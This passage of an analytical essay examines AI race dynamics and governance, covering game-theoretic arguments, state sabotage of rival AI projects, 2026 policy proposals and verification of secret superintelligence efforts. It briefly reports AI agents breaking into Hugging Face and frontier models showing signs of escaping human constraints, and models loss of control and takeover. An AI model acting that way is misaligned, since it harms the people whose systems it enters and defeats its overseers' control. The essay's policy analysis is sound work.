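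Some of the evidence since then counts against him. Senior people at most of the leading companies signed the letter, and *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown that September. A developer that preferred racing would have little reason to support a common limit, unless it expected the limit never to arrive. But public support doesn't show whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because developers in either would like everyone to stop. The signatories were also self-selected, since employees who wanted to race had no reason to sign.

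Karnofsky and the signatories could both be right. Suppose five of six developers would stop if all the others did, but the sixth wants to race regardless. The five then race because of competitive pressure from the sixth. This "pace-setter" version of the argument requires only one developer of the kind Karnofsky describes.

Careful developers may also create some of the pressure to race. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that other companies copy both Anthropic's safety practices and its race to superintelligence. If so, some companies that seem eager to race are partly reacting to Anthropic, and they might slow down more than Karnofsky expects if it withdrew.

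The disagreement matters most to a company deciding whether to stop on its own. It matters less for legislation, because Karnofsky also told 80,000 Hours that he saw no way to get risk low without government rules that bind everyone.

### Why a race between states could defeat itself

No government stands above the United States and China to impose such rules on both. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the two could still stop, because anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should also accept that racing is extremely dangerous. Their argument has six steps:

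1. The case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, great enough to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent.
2. It also assumes that states understand this and put their own survival first.
3. A rival with these beliefs would regard the project as a threat to its existence, and might attack before the project was finished.
4. A system able to defeat any army could also defeat the state that built it, if that state lost control.
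5. A system that stayed under control would give the few people in charge of it similar power over their own country.
6. Both states would therefore do better to stop together than to race, so they are in an assurance game.

In the third and most original step, Katzke and Futerman consider three ways for the leader to avoid an attack. The rival might be unaware of what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the leader would have no need to race either. The leader might keep its project secret, but it would have to hide enormous data centres, their electricity supply and the people who worked there. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. Good security stops a rival from keeping up by stealing the leader's research, but it also gives the rival more reason to bomb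 the data centres.

The fifth step is aimed at people who want the United States to win for the sake of democracy. A fast, secret project with no public say would give a few officials or executives enough power to carry out a coup. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any constitution could restrain them.

To win, a state would have to avoid all three dangers: war, loss of control and the concentration of power. If it had an independent 80 per cent chance of avoiding each, it would have a 51 per cent chance of avoiding them all. Whether it would then prefer restraint depends on how much it values winning. Suppose a government values the present balance of power at 10, dominance at 15 and failure at 0. Racing against a rival that holds back is then worth 7.7, so the government prefers that both stop. But if it puts its chance of avoiding each danger at 90 per cent, racing alone is worth 10.9, and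 it would break an agreement that its rival was keeping, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman avoid this result partly by assuming that states want security rather than dominance. The assumption is fair when arguing against people who defend racing as self-protection, but it is less reliable as a prediction about governments, which may include ambitious leaders and overconfident engineers.

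Their claim that states would need only a little trust is also fragile. They are right that the necessary *q* falls as mutual restraint becomes more attractive compared with a race. But *q* also rises as being left behind gets worse, and the first step of their argument makes being left behind very bad. If a state that stopped alone got −20 instead of 0, it would need to be 72 per cent sure that its rival would stop too, rather than 11 per cent. If a race were also nearly as disastrous, at −15 for each state, 38 per cent would be enough. The case for restraint is therefore much stronger for governments that believe a race would probably ruin both sides than for those that fear only defeat.

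### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues share the same fear of a rival's superintelligence but rely on threats instead of trust. They describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a counterpart to the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They could secretly degrade a training run, launch a cyberattack on a data centre or, in an extreme case, bomb it. The rivals have reason to act whether or not they expect the state to keep control of its AI, because a loss of control would endanger them as much as an enemy's success.

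Hendrycks and colleagues think data centres are vulnerable enough that this already describes relations between the AI powers. To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside the centres. States would still compete to use AI in their economies and armies, but they would cooperate to keep chips and model weights away from terrorists.

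Sabotage would add the penalty for racing that is missing from a prisoner's dilemma. In the first table, racing alone is worth 4 and holding back together is worth 3. If sabotage reduced the racer's payoff to 0, a chance of sabotage above 25 per cent would make holding back the better choice. The states would not need a treaty or have to trust each other's promises.

However, the threat works only if both sides can recognise a bid for dominance, and no obvious event marks one. OpenAI and Anthropic constantly improve their models for ordinary customers, using AI to do more and more of the work. A state that set its threshold too low would be threatening to attack normal business, while one that set it too high might act after the leader had already won. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting these thresholds among the "wicked problems", which have no clear technical solution.

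Threats could also start the war they were supposed to prevent. A state that feared sabotage might hide its data centres or strike first, and a government that watched its rival pull ahead might attack while it still could. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Katzke and Futerman see the same danger of attack as a reason not to race at all.

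Sabotage can delay a dangerous system but doesn't remove the ability to build one. Bombing a data centre destroys its chips, but leaves the published algorithms and any copies of the weights stored elsewhere. Sabotage also works better against a few large projects than against dozens of projects that follow them. In Yudkowsky's version of the argument, the means of building dangerous AI keep spreading, so governments would have to find and stop a growing number of smaller projects.

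### The proposals of late 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026). The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give enough authority to the staff responsible for this work, accept independent audits and have a committee of independent directors review their progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump praised the industry's "self-policing" and that nobody announced any means of enforcement. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead,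 projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves.

The accord became more specific in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to form safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, and Amazon, Microsoft and Chinese companies have not signed it. Because it sets no limit on speed, it does not slow the race in Gan's model.

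Self-policing may not be enough. Duball notes that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' worries about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Amodei wants a law that goes further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he proposed three steps: place outside evaluators inside each frontier company with the same access as employees, set common limits on the pace of progress in democratic countries, and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In November, he expanded the plan into five principles for American legislation, covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and government power to block risky training.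 The speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and likely to let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

These limits might achieve less than Amodei hopes. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock calculate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by only 126 days. Amodei's other principles could extend this delay, but a much longer one would need longer waits or a direct limit on capability.

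The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further than Amodei's position. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason magazine, 2026) objects that the ban would cover existing systems. It also reports that Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

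The Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Andy Burnham would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the Compact could in principle reach the most important developers.

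| Proposal | Who it would bind | Limit on speed | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six American companies, voluntarily | None | Auditors whom the companies hire |
| Amodei's principles | Frontier developers in the United States, if Congress passes a law | Waiting periods and power to block risky training | Evaluators inside the companies |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developers in the United States, if Congress passes it | A pause and a ban | Probably the new federal department |
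| Manchester Compact | Countries that agree to join, on terms still undecided | None so far | Independent checks, still undefined |

None of the four proposals would limit how fast Chinese developers can advance. Those that limit speed would apply in only one country, and the one open to the most members would require the least. An American law could still do a good deal to slow Chinese developers, because they would have less to copy. But if the law lasted long enough, they would catch up, and it would no longer cover every developer at the frontier.

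Even an American law on AI is not close to passing. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and that their leaders want legislation. But Trump opposes it and could veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

### The charge of regulatory capture

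According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. Heavy rules can protect large companies from small ones. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on them, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. A speed limit could also help the leading companies stay ahead. Amodei wrote in his September essay that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do vital safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

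His more detailed proposals make the charge less convincing. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obey it. A company seeking protection would more likely want one weak national standard and immunity for anyone who met it. The waiting period would also most burden the company with the strongest new model, which has often been Anthropic.

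Sacks has identified a real conflict of interest. When competitors agree to improve their products more slowly, customers usually lose, and competition law exists partly to stop such agreements. Amodei accepts that some of the coordination he wants is legally difficult and would need government support. But a rule can benefit Anthropic and also reduce the danger, so Anthropic's motives don't settle whether the rule is good. Congress could deal with much of the problem by applying the expensive requirements only to developers whose models exceed a high level of capability, and by letting regulators rather than the companies decide how long each delay lasts.

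### What China has said

Official Chinese statements express growing concern about advanced AI. On 3 November 2026, the country's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (ifeng, 2026). The same month, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

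The two statements make it harder to claim that China's leaders have never considered the danger, though neither is a promise to slow down. Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on both governments taking the danger seriously. The United States and China have begun to cooperate on a small scale. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would help after an accident that both sides wanted to contain, but not against a secret project.

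The terms of an agreement may be harder to accept than the idea of one. Amodei wants to seek Chinese cooperation while keeping the export controls on chips, and he hopes that pacing will preserve the American lead. For China, agreeing could mean staying behind. Suppose mutual restraint is worth only 3 to China instead of the 10 in the assurance game, and the other values stay the same. China should then hold back only if it thinks the United States is more than 50 per cent likely to do so, up from 11 per cent. Relaxing some of the export controls in return for inspections might make restraint more attractive to China, but it would also leave China's developers stronger if the agreement collapsed.

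### What verification would have to detect

Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections can reveal too little to confirm that a state is complying, or enough to expose its military secrets. A state would rather pay for an arms race than risk exposing those secrets.

Katzke and Futerman accept that this rules out a treaty on AI in general, because civilian and military AI look alike and both will be everywhere. They think a superintelligence project is a better target. Such a project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can find without revealing anything new. A state could also keep those data centres separate from the chips its armed forces use. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices built into chips could provide further evidence.

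Satellite monitoring works well for a new training run that needs a new data centre, but badly for automated AI research on chips a company already owns. From above, a data centre looks the same whether it is being used to serve customers or to run millions of AI researchers. To tell the difference, inspectors would need records of how the company used its chips, or people inside with access to its research. Embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei proposes could also check whether a company had used a new model to develop its successor before the waiting period ended. The United States and China would both have to admit such people to their most valuable laboratories, which is a much bigger concession than allowing satellites overhead.

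A better algorithm is even harder to detect, since it may exist only as a few pages of code. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become more difficult if developers learned to spread a training run over many sites, or if better algorithms made training runs much smaller. An agreement that limits the number of chips would therefore need a lower limit every year or two, and inspectors would have more places to watch each time.

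Combining several methods helps only if they fail for different reasons. Four independent methods that each caught 50 per cent of violations would together catch 94 per cent. But a project small enough to fit into an ordinary data centre might go undetected by satellites, power records and chip inventories all at once.

The speed of takeoff determines how long inspectors have to find a secret project. Suppose they take six months on average, with the same chance of finding it in each month it stays hidden, and governments then need three months to stop it.

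| Length of the secret takeoff | Chance of finding it before it ends | Chance of finding it at least three months before it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 year | 86% | 78% |
| 4 months | 49% | 15% |

Inspectors who are nearly certain to catch cheating in time during a slow takeoff will probably fail to do so during a fast one. A developer also gains more by cheating when progress is fast, because the same months of secret work put it further ahead.

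Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be far from perfect and still sustain an agreement, because each state needs only enough confidence to prefer restraint. That may be true, but preventing a catastrophe is a stricter test. A government might reasonably keep to a treaty while believing that each of the ten other members had a 5 per cent chance of cheating undetected. If those chances were independent, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one member was cheating, and in the "any" version of the argument, one could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

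Inspectors would have more time to detect a violation if the limits applied well before AI could take over AI research. A developer that broke the agreement would then have to make more progress in secret before its takeoff began. If that took an extra year, the chance of finding the four-month takeoff in time would rise from 15 to 89 per cent. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said in July 2026 that the leading companies thought they could be close to automating AI research, so governments may have little time to agree on such early limits.
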